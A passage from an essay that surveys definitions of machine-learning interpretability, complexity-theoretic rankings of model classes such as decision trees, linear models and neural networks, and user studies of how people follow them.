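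Beisbart and Räz make the more basic complaint that the distinction between explaining and interpreting is "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be strange if networks were already explainable. These researchers usually don't have an explanation they want to improve, but are trying to understand a model. Beisbart and Räz would rather treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing and define both by objectual understanding, which means understanding a whole subject and not only why one fact holds. This involves answering several kinds of question, and they allow that the answers may not form a unified picture.

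The complaint is fair as a point about usage. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that they meant to reform the usage, which researchers had not settled, and that a list of weights does explain a prediction in Hempel's sense. But the reform makes "explainable" nearly useless for telling models apart, because every model counts as explainable. All the differences that people care about then fall under "more understandable", a term Erasmus and colleagues leave to psychology and the social sciences.

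### Predicting what the model will do

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* instead defines interpretability relative to a user. It counts a model as interpretable for that user if the model meets four conditions based on symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves something the same, such as a quarter turn of a square.

The condition called *inference equivariance* makes precise the idea that a user can predict the model's outputs. Suppose a loan model outputs 1 or 0, and a bank employee knows that 1 means "high risk". There are two routes from an applicant's record to a verdict in the employee's own words:

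| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the model | Run the model on the record and get 1 | Translate 1 into "high risk" |
| Through the employee's head | Translate the record into "low income, large debts" | Predict "high risk" from a mental model |

The diagram of these routes "commutes" if both lead to the same verdict for every possible record *x*, so that *t*(*f*(*x*)) = *h*(*s*(*x*)), where *f* is the model, *h* is the employee's mental model, *s* translates inputs and *t* translates outputs. One mismatch is enough to fail, so someone who ignores both splits in the example tree would fail even if 90% of their predictions were right.

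The paper treats this condition as necessary but not sufficient, partly because nobody can check it directly for large inputs. Even a ten-by-ten image of black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. The paper wrongly puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is larger by some fifty orders of magnitude, but checking every version is still infeasible. *Information invariance* is meant to help by requiring a much smaller summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output, so that the user can ignore the individual pixels. By itself, this requirement excludes hardly any models. A network's own predicted probability is such a summary, since someone who knows it learns nothing more about the network's answer by looking at the image.

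Whether a model counts as interpretable therefore depends mostly on the remaining conditions. One of them, *concept-closure invariance*, requires that a word and its translation apply to exactly the same things. "Black" may become "noir" but not "un", because the French word for "one" applies to different things. Without this condition, the employee could translate both 1 and 0 as "some risk", and the diagram would commute even though the employee understood nothing. A tree or an additive model that works on single pixels fails the condition, since no ordinary concept corresponds to the brightness of pixel 57. The same kind of model can pass if its inputs are income and age.

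*Structural invariance* requires the model to belong to a class that the user can reason about. Someone who can think only in linear terms needs a linear model. If users in medical risk scoring need the predicted risk to always rise with certain inputs, an unconstrained deep network is not interpretable in that field, however accurate it is.

The definition doesn't label whole model classes interpretable or opaque. Linear models and trees meet it when their inputs are familiar and their form suits the user. Large networks usually don't, because their internal variables don't match any of the user's concepts or because the user can't reason about their form.

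### Two switches and one light

Exclusive-or (XOR) shows how much interpretability depends on the user. Many staircases have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and the light is on when exactly one of them is up. Let *A* and *B* stand for the two switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down.

| *A* | *B* | Light | *A* + *B* − 2 × max(0, *A* + *B* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
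| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No linear rule β + *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*B* can produce the third column. Its predictions for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 2β + *w*₁ + *w*₂, and so do its predictions for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but in the third column the first pair adds up to 0 and the second to 2. Adding a cut-off doesn't help. If the light were on whenever the linear score passed some value *c*, the two "on" scores would add up to more than 2*c* and the two "off" scores to at most 2*c*, which is impossible because the sums are equal.

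A decision tree that tests *A* and then *B* gives the right answer at each of its four endpoints.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* describes two people given a probabilistic version of this rule. A student can reason only with linear scores, while a researcher can also use a hinge, as in the last column. The model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student. The researcher's formula is also a tiny neural network, with one hidden unit that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. So the definition excludes only networks that are too large or too strange for the user.

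The student is artificial, since any real student could memorize four rows. A real student might also say that the light is on when the switches differ. Let *D* be 1 if the switches differ and 0 if they don't. The rule is then *f* = *D*, which is linear, so the student can follow it. The function is the same and the student still reasons only in linear terms, but the student now has one more concept. Whether a model passes therefore depends on the user's concepts as well as on the forms the user can reason with, and adding to one can make up for a gap in the other. This is the problem of engineered inputs again, although the engineered input here is an idea that everyone has.

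### A template for definitions

In June 2026, several of the same researchers went further in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026). They offer a procedure that turns premises about a user, who could be a person or another AI system, into formal conditions and then into ways of training models. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, they propose three premises. The model must use concepts as the user does, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in a way the user can work through.

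They replace strict agreement about concepts with agreement about the direction of change. If a user thinks that enlarging an apple in a picture increases its "size", the model's score for "size" must also go up, by any amount. Current networks can fail to meet even this requirement. Barbiero and colleagues took a picture of a handwritten digit, made copies with more and more red, and asked three networks that handle both images and text which copies were redder. The networks disagreed with one another in most cases and departed widely from the true order. Two of them sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped places. Yet one of these two did contain the right information, since matching new pictures to an ordered set of examples in its internal representation recovered the correct order without retraining.

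Barbiero and colleagues examined how much outputs depend on concepts in Steerling-8B, a language model built around named concepts, about 33,000 of which came from supervised training. The 500 most active concepts almost entirely determined its next-word predictions. They admit that 500 concepts are still hard for a person to inspect, but cutting them to 16 made the predictions worse.

They nevertheless conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. The results from their own small language models only partly support this. The model that predicted from concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a component that could use other information closed most of the gap, but the whole model's output then depends on more than the concepts, which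 violates one of the three premises. Only the part that predicts from concepts, which users can separate from the rest, meets the definition.

Their comparison of existing methods also has odd results. Linear models and trees fail all three conditions, and so do circuits and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a long list of features. Linear models and trees fail because nothing in their design guarantees that their inputs are concepts the user shares. That is reasonable when the inputs are pixels, but the inputs to a loan model that uses income and debts plainly are shared concepts. A definition that groups this model with a circuit in a large network misses the difference people wanted it to capture.

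### One notation for every model

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) uses one kind of diagram to represent many kinds of model. The diagrams come from category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine. A wire stands for a variable, and a box stands for a process that turns some variables into others. Linear models, decision trees and transformers can all be drawn this way.

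A diagram alone doesn't make a model interpretable, so Tull and colleagues add an interpretation, which assigns "human-friendly" terms to the wires and boxes. In an image model, it might assign "brightness" to a variable, and "dark" and "bright" to its values 0 and 1. An interpretation can be partial, leaving some components without a meaning. In a linear loan model or a small tree, every component has a meaning. In a transformer, usually only the inputs and outputs do, because the parts between them have no prior meaning.

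When the parts of a diagram have meanings, people can reason from it. If no path of wires leads from an applicant's address to the score, the address cannot affect the score. People can also cut the diagram, set a variable to a chosen value and work out what follows, as researchers do when they reason about interventions in causal models. Tull and colleagues therefore count causal models as interpretable alongside linear and rule-based ones, although causal models need not be small or simple. The common notation makes it easier to see what linear models and trees offer, but they offer different things.

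### What every definition leaves open

None of these definitions determines whether a model is interpretable until someone adds something the definition leaves out. The same is true of the looser definitions. One by Murdoch and colleagues (2019), quoted by Beisbart and Räz, requires that people extract relevant knowledge from a model about relationships in the data or ones the model has learned. A network counts as interpretable once someone learns something relevant from it, so the result depends almost entirely on what "relevant" means. Besides its general definition, *GFGE* defines separate capacities for data, models, results, methods applied after training, and explanations. A bank's data can be interpretable while its model is not, and an applicant may fail to understand an explanation that the analyst finds clear. *GFGE* describes these as working definitions relative to an observer,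 not as scales of measurement.

| Definition | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Erasmus and colleagues | What makes an explanation more understandable to this user |
| *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* | The user's concepts and the models the user can reason with |
| Barbiero and colleagues | The user, and the premises about what that user needs |
| Tull and colleagues | The stock of human-friendly terms |
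| Murdoch and colleagues | Which knowledge is relevant |
| *GFGE* | What is meaningful to the observer, given a task and background |

Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that one can apply their framework only after deciding which features of explanations provide understanding. Barbiero and colleagues compare their premises to Euclid's postulates, since changing them gives a different but consistent theory. They add that once the premises are fixed, interpretability is an objective property that researchers can check without a user study, and that studies with people are needed only to choose the premises and decide how to present the result. This division is useful, but it leaves the harder part of the problem to the studies.

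A definition could avoid the gap by setting a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of parameters. It would then apply to every model without further input, but someone would still have to show that the limit corresponds to what people understand. Any definition of interpretability as understanding by people will probably need some information about those people.

### Who wins if the definition has a gap?

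Monists can accept that whether a model is interpretable depends on the user. Whether something is poisonous depends on the animal, since chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people, but "poisonous" still has one meaning. Poisons also work in many different ways, and the word means the same thing for all of them. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* makes a similar reply to those who doubt that a universal definition is possible. Three of the four conditions in its definition refer to a human user, so a single definition can allow for differences between users.

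The reply works against people who infer pluralism from the variety of users, but not against Räz, whose argument concerns one person with one aim. Testing his argument means keeping the user fixed and looking at what goes into the gap.

Barbiero and colleagues make a single definition possible by describing each class of models by a transformation that leaves its members unchanged. For linear functions, the transformation replaces the prediction at a point with the average of the predictions at equal distances on either side. For example, at *a* = 30, the function 20 + 2*a* + 5*b* predicts 90, 95 and 100 for *b* = 2, 3 and 4. The average of the outer two is 95, so the prediction at *b* = 3 stays the same. The example tree fails this test. With *b* = 1, it predicts 100 at *a* = 39 and 150 at both 41 and 43, so averaging the outer two gives 125 at *a* = 41, where the tree predicts 150.

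For functions that are constant within regions, such as trees, the transformation is a shift within one region. Moving *a* from 30 to 35 leaves the tree's prediction at 100. With *b* at 2, the same move raises the linear model's prediction from 90 to 100, so the linear model fails this test.

The definition has a problem with users who can follow both kinds of model, because it requires a model to stay the same under every transformation on the user's list. If the list includes both averaging and shifting, only constant functions qualify, which are the functions that Räz found the two families share. A user who understands more kinds of model would therefore have fewer interpretable ones. To avoid this, one can keep two lists and accept a model that satisfies either. One could also use a single transformation that leaves both kinds of model unchanged and alters everything else, but writing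 it down would amount to naming the two kinds again.

A monist can define interpretability for every model in a single sentence, roughly that a model is interpretable for a person if it belongs to a class that the person can reason about. This counts against the stronger pluralist claim that the word changes its meaning from one model class to the next. But for someone who can follow linear models, small trees and sums of curves, "a class that the person can reason about" means any class on the list that Räz drew up. The definition does not explain why those classes are on the list and others are not.

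A monist could still explain why certain kinds of model count as interpretable if one principle predicted which models a given person can follow, whatever their form. Pluralism about means would then lose much of its interest. The obvious candidates for such a principle are limits on how many parts or steps a person can keep in mind at once.

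## Can models be ranked on a single scale of interpretability?

If people understand some models and not others because they can follow only a limited number of steps, then counting steps should rank models. Computer scientists have a theory for counting the steps a computer needs, and Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use it to rank classes of models in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They call decision trees more interpretable than neural networks with respect to a question about a prediction if a computer can answer that question more easily for trees.

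### What is hard for a computer

A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. With a square or cube, doubling the size multiplies the work by about four or eight. Trying every combination of yes-or-no inputs takes far longer, because each extra input doubles the work. Thirty inputs have about a billion combinations, and sixty have about a billion billion.

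NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take a long search, as with a large sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it could be used to solve all of them quickly. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Problems that are both in NP and NP-hard are called NP-complete.

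A counting problem asks how many solutions there are. Computer scientists believe that the hardest of these, called #P-complete, are harder than NP-complete problems.

### Three questions about a loan

Suppose a bank gives applicants 3 points for a steady job, 2 for savings and 2 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 4 points. This is a linear threshold model, with weights 3, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 4. An applicant who has all three, written (1, 1, 1), scores 7 and gets the loan.

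The smallest number of changes that would reverse this decision is two. Losing the job leaves 4 points, which is still enough, but losing both the job and the savings leaves 2, which is too few.

The smallest set of inputs that guarantees approval, whatever the others are, again has two inputs. The job alone guarantees only 3 points, but the job and savings guarantee 5, and any other pair also guarantees approval. Such a set is called a sufficient reason.

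If the bank knows only that someone has a job, the form can be completed in four ways, with scores of 3, 5, 5 and 7. Three of these lead to approval.

For linear models, the computer can find the first two answers without trying combinations of inputs. It ranks the inputs by how strongly they favour the decision, then changes or fixes them from the top down. Counting has no such shortcut in general, because the computer must find how many combinations of weights reach the threshold.

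Counting is easy with a decision tree. A tree for the same loan rule could check for a job, then savings, and then a guarantor only if the first two answers differ. Of the people with jobs, half have savings and a quarter have a guarantor but no savings, and both groups get approved. The remaining quarter have neither and get rejected. The endpoints never overlap, so the computer can add up the shares of those that lead to approval.

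But finding the smallest sufficient set is hard for trees. The questions on an applicant's path always form a sufficient set, though not always the smallest one. For example, if a tree splits first on home address and then on the same debt question in both branches, the path includes the address even though debts alone decide the result. A computer can quickly check a proposed set by looking for an endpoint that is compatible with it but has the opposite verdict, but there may be an enormous number of sets to check.

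### Linear models and trees change places

Barceló and colleagues work out how hard it is to answer these questions, and to check whether a given set is sufficient, for three classes of model with yes-or-no inputs: decision diagrams, linear threshold models and multilayer neural networks. The decision diagrams, which include decision trees as a special case, allow branches to merge but never test the same input twice on one path.

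| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear threshold models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that flip the prediction | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given set sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

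Checking whether a set of features is sufficient for a network's prediction is a coNP problem, so a "no" is quick to verify, because one completion that changes the prediction shows that the set is not sufficient. Finding the network's smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which probably makes it harder than NP-complete problems. A computer has to search through many sets, and even checking one of them is hard.

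Networks are never easier than linear models or decision diagrams, which fits the common view that they are less interpretable. But the order of the other two depends on the question. Linear models are easier for finding the smallest sufficient set, and diagrams are easier for counting. Finding the smallest sufficient set is already hard for decision trees, so the order of Räz's two paradigms also depends on the question. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide which question matters more. The theory cannot settle this, because "NP-complete" and "polynomial time" are not quantities that one can weight and add.

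The list of questions is also open-ended. *ExplAIner* (2026) presents a formal language for asking questions about classifiers and proves that one question in this language is hard to answer even about decision trees. Under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time program could answer it, even if the program could call a perfect solver for NP problems.

The reversal is narrower than the table suggests. Counting is hard for linear models only when the weights have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can add the inputs one at a time and keep a table of how many combinations produce each total. For weights 3, 2 and 2, the totals 0, 3, 4 and 7 each come up once and the totals 2 and 5 each come up twice, so four of the eight combinations total at least 4. With fifty inputs and weights between 1 and 10, the table has at most 501 rows, while there are about a million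 billion combinations. Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can quickly approximate the count for any linear model, which is not true for networks. So a simple points system, with small whole-number weights, is at least as easy as a decision diagram on all four questions, and a monist who considered only linear models of this kind could keep a single ranking.

### One prediction or all of them

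A second reversal appears when the question is about all predictions at once. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set of inputs globally sufficient if knowing their values settles the prediction in every possible case. In the loan model, only the set of all three inputs qualifies, because job and savings alone don't settle the result for anyone who has one but not the other.

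| Smallest sufficient set | For one prediction | For all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Linear threshold models | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The global question is harder than the question about a single prediction for linear models, but not for the other classes. This is because a single prediction can have a huge number of minimal sufficient sets, meaning sets from which no input can be dropped. The applicant with everything has three, and the number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Globally there is always exactly one such set, so a computer can discard unnecessary inputs in any order and reach the same result.

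For linear models, the hard part is telling whether an input is unnecessary. The guarantor matters if some combination of the other weights falls short of the threshold by 2 points or less. When the weights have many digits, checking this amounts to the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. When the weights are small whole numbers, the table of totals makes this easy to check, so decision diagrams lose this advantage too.

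Bassan and colleagues call trees and networks "more globally interpretable" with respect to this question. This is misleading because the answer is only a list of the inputs that a model ever uses. A person who learns that a network uses all 46 of its inputs still understands very little of the function it computes.

A result in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) makes the problem worse. The paper studies sets of features that settle a prediction only with some chosen probability, such as 90%. For a single prediction, knowing more features can lower this probability. Suppose a bank approves an applicant who has a job and a guarantor but no savings. If all combinations are equally likely, a random applicant has a 50% chance of approval, but a random applicant without savings has only a 25% chance. Averaged over all applicants, though, knowing more never lowers the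 probability. The chance that a random applicant gets the same result is 50% when nothing is known about them, and 62.5% when they have the same savings status.

In the global case, a computer can start with all the inputs and drop them one by one until dropping any more would take the probability below the target. If a fixed dataset supplies the probabilities, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including neural networks. The problem stays NP-hard for single predictions, even for decision trees with independent inputs, but on the global question a network counts as easy, just like a tree. However, the method only runs the model repeatedly without looking inside it, so a person learns very little from it.

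### Combining models

A person can follow one small decision tree, but hardly anyone can follow a vote among hundreds. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) examine the cause of this difficulty in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. The questions they study stay hard even when every model in the ensemble has a fixed, small size, so using small models does not remove the difficulty.

Limiting the number of members does help with trees. If each of three trees has 100 endpoints, there are at most a million combinations of endpoints, and a computer can check them all. With fifty such trees, there could be 10¹⁰⁰. For a fixed number of trees, four of the five problems that Bassan and colleagues study can therefore be solved in polynomial time: checking a sufficient set, finding the fewest changes, counting completions and computing SHAP values. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient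 set, is already NP-hard for one tree.

With linear models, two members are enough to cause trouble. Suppose one model approves applicants with at least 1,000 points and another approves those with at most 1,000. If the bank requires both votes, it approves only people with exactly 1,000 points. Finding out whether such a person could exist means solving the subset-sum problem. Checking a sufficient set and finding the fewest changes are thus hard for two linear models, and the smallest sufficient set becomes as hard as for networks with five. (Subset-sum is again hard only when the numbers are long.)

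Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally better than many shallow ones. People may prefer the opposite. If each of a thousand trees splits only once, their sum is an additive model, which people can read as one plot per input.

Additive models do not have a fixed place on the scale either. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, find that the difficulty of computing explanations depends on the inputs and on what the curves are made of. If each input has only a few possible values, a computer can try them all to find the highest and lowest points of every curve, and then find the fewest changes or the smallest sufficient set in polynomial time. If the inputs can take many values, these problems stay easy for smooth curves made of simple polynomials but become hard if each curve is a neural network or a set of boosted trees. Yet in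 either case, a doctor could see the highest point of the curve for age on a plot, as precisely as the plot allows.

The scale agrees better with Räz on interactions, which he counts among his four dimensions. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies additive models whose parts are neural networks. When each part takes one input, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient set grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, although each check can be hard. When parts can combine several inputs, the problem becomes as hard as for unrestricted networks, even if the number of inputs per part has a fixed limit. The scale still does not distinguish a messy interaction from an orderly one, such as a row of six yes-or-no questions in a tree.

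Refaeli and colleagues make the problem manageable by requiring a stricter kind of sufficient set. Suppose a model has two parts that share an input. When that input is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the shared input doesn't affect the prediction. The stricter test uses the worst value of each part separately, which gives −4, so the explanation has to include more inputs. The resulting explanations are always valid but may be larger than necessary. In tests on nine benchmarks, they were still smaller than those from standard methods, and the models were much more accurate than additive models without interactions.

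### Looking for circuits

These questions are all about a model's inputs, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask similar ones about the inner parts of multilayer networks. They call a circuit sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to work for all inputs. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and no efficient method can reliably find a circuit close in size to the smallest one.

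It is much easier to find a circuit with at least one unit known to be indispensable. One can remove units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. That unit is essential to the circuit, but many of the remaining units may do nothing.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this is roughly what existing tools find. One well-known tool, from Conmy and colleagues (2023), removes a component whenever this barely changes the network's behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find truly minimal circuits. This may explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts, and why some match the network on the inputs used to find them but not on others.

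### How much do worst cases matter?

A class of models is called hard when no known method is fast for all its members as they grow, but particular members may be easy. A network with three yes-or-no inputs has only eight possible input combinations, so a computer can answer any question about its predictions by checking them all. Good solvers also handle many large NP-complete problems. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the search for a circuit that works on one input into a form these solvers accept.

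An imperfect answer may also be good enough. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys methods for finding the fewest changes that would reverse a decision. Most methods in use find changes that work but cannot guarantee that they are the fewest or smallest. A rejected loan applicant who hears that three changes would secure the loan has learned something useful, even if two would have been enough. However, the paper also shows that in some settings it is hard even to come close to the best answer, so an applicant might get a list of twenty changes when two would do.

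Trained networks may have some structure that makes them easier to interpret than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it, since different methods for finding circuits often disagree. The theory is also too coarse to distinguish between most real networks. Barceló and colleagues use a more refined version to show that, under some assumptions about the weights, networks with 6 layers are easier to interpret than networks with 36.

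A more basic limitation is that an answer a computer finds quickly may not help a person understand the model. A computer can count the completions of a decision tree with a million endpoints almost instantly, but nobody could read the tree. The scale ranks classes, not individual models, so it puts this tree in the same place as a tree with two questions. Conversely, the formula for two switches and one light is a tiny neural network that anyone can understand, yet it belongs to the hard class. A correct answer can also be useless, such as a sufficient set of 300 pixels.

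Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how well a formal notion of interpretability matches common opinion about a subjective one. They do not claim to have found the right notion. The match is good for networks as a class, but one can infer little from it about any particular model, and the scale depends on the questions one chooses.

### Counting a reader's steps

Another way to build a scale is to count the steps a person takes when reading a model. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, observe that people usually introduce a linear model one weight at a time, read a tree one split at a time, and look at clusters one by one. They therefore define an "interpretable step" as changing one weight in a linear model, splitting one leaf of a tree in two, or splitting one cluster in two. A model's complexity is the smallest number of steps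 needed to build it from the simplest model in its class.

The framework of Bertsimas and colleagues recovers the usual measures, which are the number of non-zero weights, the number of splits and the number of clusters. It also gives the linear model 20 + 2*a* + 5*b* and the example tree the same score, because the model has two weights and the tree has two splits. But the scores are comparable only if a weight is as hard to understand as a split, and the framework doesn't establish that. Bertsimas and colleagues call the definition of a step a modelling choice. A monist can welcome the framework as a single template, but someone has to define the steps separately for each class of model. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) also analyses complexity separately for models based on the importance of inputs,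 on rules and on comparison with past cases.

Even within one class, the number of steps doesn't fully measure interpretability. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a child's age as 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with both measurements rescaled to a common range. Its average squared error is 0.25, compared with 2.04 for a model with neither term. Reading the height term first gives a partial model with an error of 1.13. Reading the weight term first gives an error of 4.74, worse than using neither term, because its coefficient is negative but heavier children tend to be older. Both orders take two steps, but only the first gives a sensible partial model.

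Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also measure how accurate the partial models are. This captures something about reading that counting steps misses, but it makes the score depend on the data as well as the function, so the same formula could score as easier to read for one group of children than for another. To compare a weight with a split, researchers would have to time people reading both and check what they understood.

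## What do experiments show about how well people follow different kinds of model?

Counting weights or splits measures interpretability only if people find models with fewer of them easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three ways to evaluate interpretability. Researchers can give a model to the people who will use it, such as doctors making diagnoses, and see whether they do their job better. They can recruit ordinary people for a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output for a new case (forward simulation) or working out what would have to change to get a different output (counterfactual simulation). Or they can measure a proxy, such as the depth of a tree, without testing people.

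Doshi-Velez and Kim think a proxy is most appropriate once experiments with people have supported it, but they also accept one when a method is at an early stage or when experiments on people would be unethical. A proxy alone cannot establish that people understand a model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to make them simulatable, but this works only if people can follow trees of that depth. Even Barbiero and colleagues, who treat interpretability as a formal property once the premises are fixed, hold that user studies are the way to test whether a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

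Some researchers now use AI models in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one program with explanations of a model and another without them, then estimates how much the explanations would help people from the difference in how well the two programs predict the model. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can make predictions without using the explanation. In half of that paper's test cases the model being simulated is wrong, so a simulator cannot score well just by knowing the right answers. Experiments with people need the same precaution, because someone who knows a lot about loans may guess a loan model's output without understanding the model.

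### Trees against weights

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues gave inexperienced users credit-scoring problems to solve with tables, trees or lists of rules. The users were more accurate with tables and preferred them, whereas users in a 1992 study of games preferred trees to tables. All three formats can express the same function, so these studies show that notation matters, but they do not compare trees with linear models.

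In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared how well people follow three kinds of model. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on invented data with two to five inputs. For each model, participants worked out its yes-or-no answer for one case, with blanks to fill in. They then gave its answer after a small change to one input, without the blanks. Guessing would give the right answer half the time on each task and a quarter of the time on both.

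| Participants who answered correctly | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| After changing one input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Trees came first on every measure. The network came last, although its gap from logistic regression on the original case could be due to chance.

These figures are weaker evidence about linear models than they seem, because participants saw the logistic regression as a worksheet. They multiplied each input by its weight, added up the results, put the total into a formula containing a power of 2.7, and answered yes if the result was more than 0.5. But the result is more than 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so anyone who understood the equation could have skipped the formula, which was the hardest step. The second task should also have been easy. If the weight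 on *a* is 0.2 and *a* falls by 4, the total falls by 0.8, whatever the other inputs are. Participants could see their earlier calculations, but any mistake in them would have carried over. The low scores may therefore reflect arithmetic and layout as much as the form of the model.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) reduced the arithmetic that participants had to do. They trained one neural network to judge wine quality and another to judge whether mushrooms are edible, each with six inputs. They then approximated each network with a small decision tree and with a linear model, and chose test cases so that each approximation agreed with the network 90% of the time. The 340 participants, recruited online, saw the tree, the linear model's weights or a mixture of the two. They first predicted the network's answer in 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes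 from memory, and learned the right answer each time. In 40 more cases, they tried to reverse the network's answer by changing one input.

| Task | Data | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, explanation in view | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict from memory | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the answer | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |
| Reverse the answer | Mushrooms | No significant difference | No significant difference |

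Neither trees nor weights did better throughout. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that trees did better on the mushroom data because the relations in those data are less linear and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. People who saw trees did much worse once the tree was out of sight, while people who saw weights did about as well from memory. Rawshan and colleagues also reviewed earlier comparisons of rules and weights, and the results were just as mixed.

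These results count against the idea that one class of model is always easier to follow. They are weaker evidence against a single scale of interpretability, because such a scale could rank the mushroom tree and the wine tree differently. To rule out a single scale, the order of the same two models would have to reverse when the task changes, and Rawshan and colleagues report no such reversal within either dataset. On mushrooms, for example, the tree lost its lead over the weights when people had to reverse the answer, but the weights did not overtake it.

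Another reason for the low score for reversing answers with the wine tree is that people who had seen trees made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past one of the tree's cutting points. The network's answer changed at a different point, so a small step often wasn't enough. If a bank used the tree itself to make decisions, a step just past the right cutting point would reverse the decision.

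The best evidence for Räz's view comes from a smaller study that Rawshan and colleagues ran first, in which 24 students thought aloud as they worked. To predict an answer from weights, students did rough sums or judged by the inputs that counted most. To predict one from a tree, they followed its questions downwards. To reverse an answer, they worked backwards from the weights or looked for a cutting point to cross. The only strategy the researchers linked to both forms was relying on whatever came to mind most easily. So people seem to use a linear model and a tree in different ways, even when both stand for the same network.

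### Is size the common factor?

Different routes could still have something in common, such as the number of steps a person takes. Slack and colleagues tested a measure of this kind, the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one case. In one tree, a case that ended at depth 5 took 17 operations, and one that ended at depth 10 took 32. Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and for trees they also made more mistakes.

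Accuracy showed no clear trend for logistic regression or networks. Participants failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on one. But Slack and colleagues did not test trees or linear models that long, so people may have failed because of the networks' length or because of the type of model.

Steps can also differ in how much effort they take within a single class of model. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suit various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and met their other conditions. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether a change in the facts would affect whether it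 was right.

People took about one second longer for each extra line in the rules, but this effect was reliable for only one of the two topics. Each extra concept, such as a combination of conditions that several rules refer to, added about six seconds. Repeating a condition across rules had no reliable effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of defining it once and using its name. Accuracy hardly varied with any of these changes, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed.

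Counting a line and a concept as one step each would therefore give wrong predictions of how long people take. The results are still somewhat encouraging for a monist, because each kind of complexity had a similar effect across both topics and all three tasks. Lage and colleagues think this points to common principles for designing explanations. But they tested only rule sets, so their results do not show how many seconds a weight in a linear model would add.

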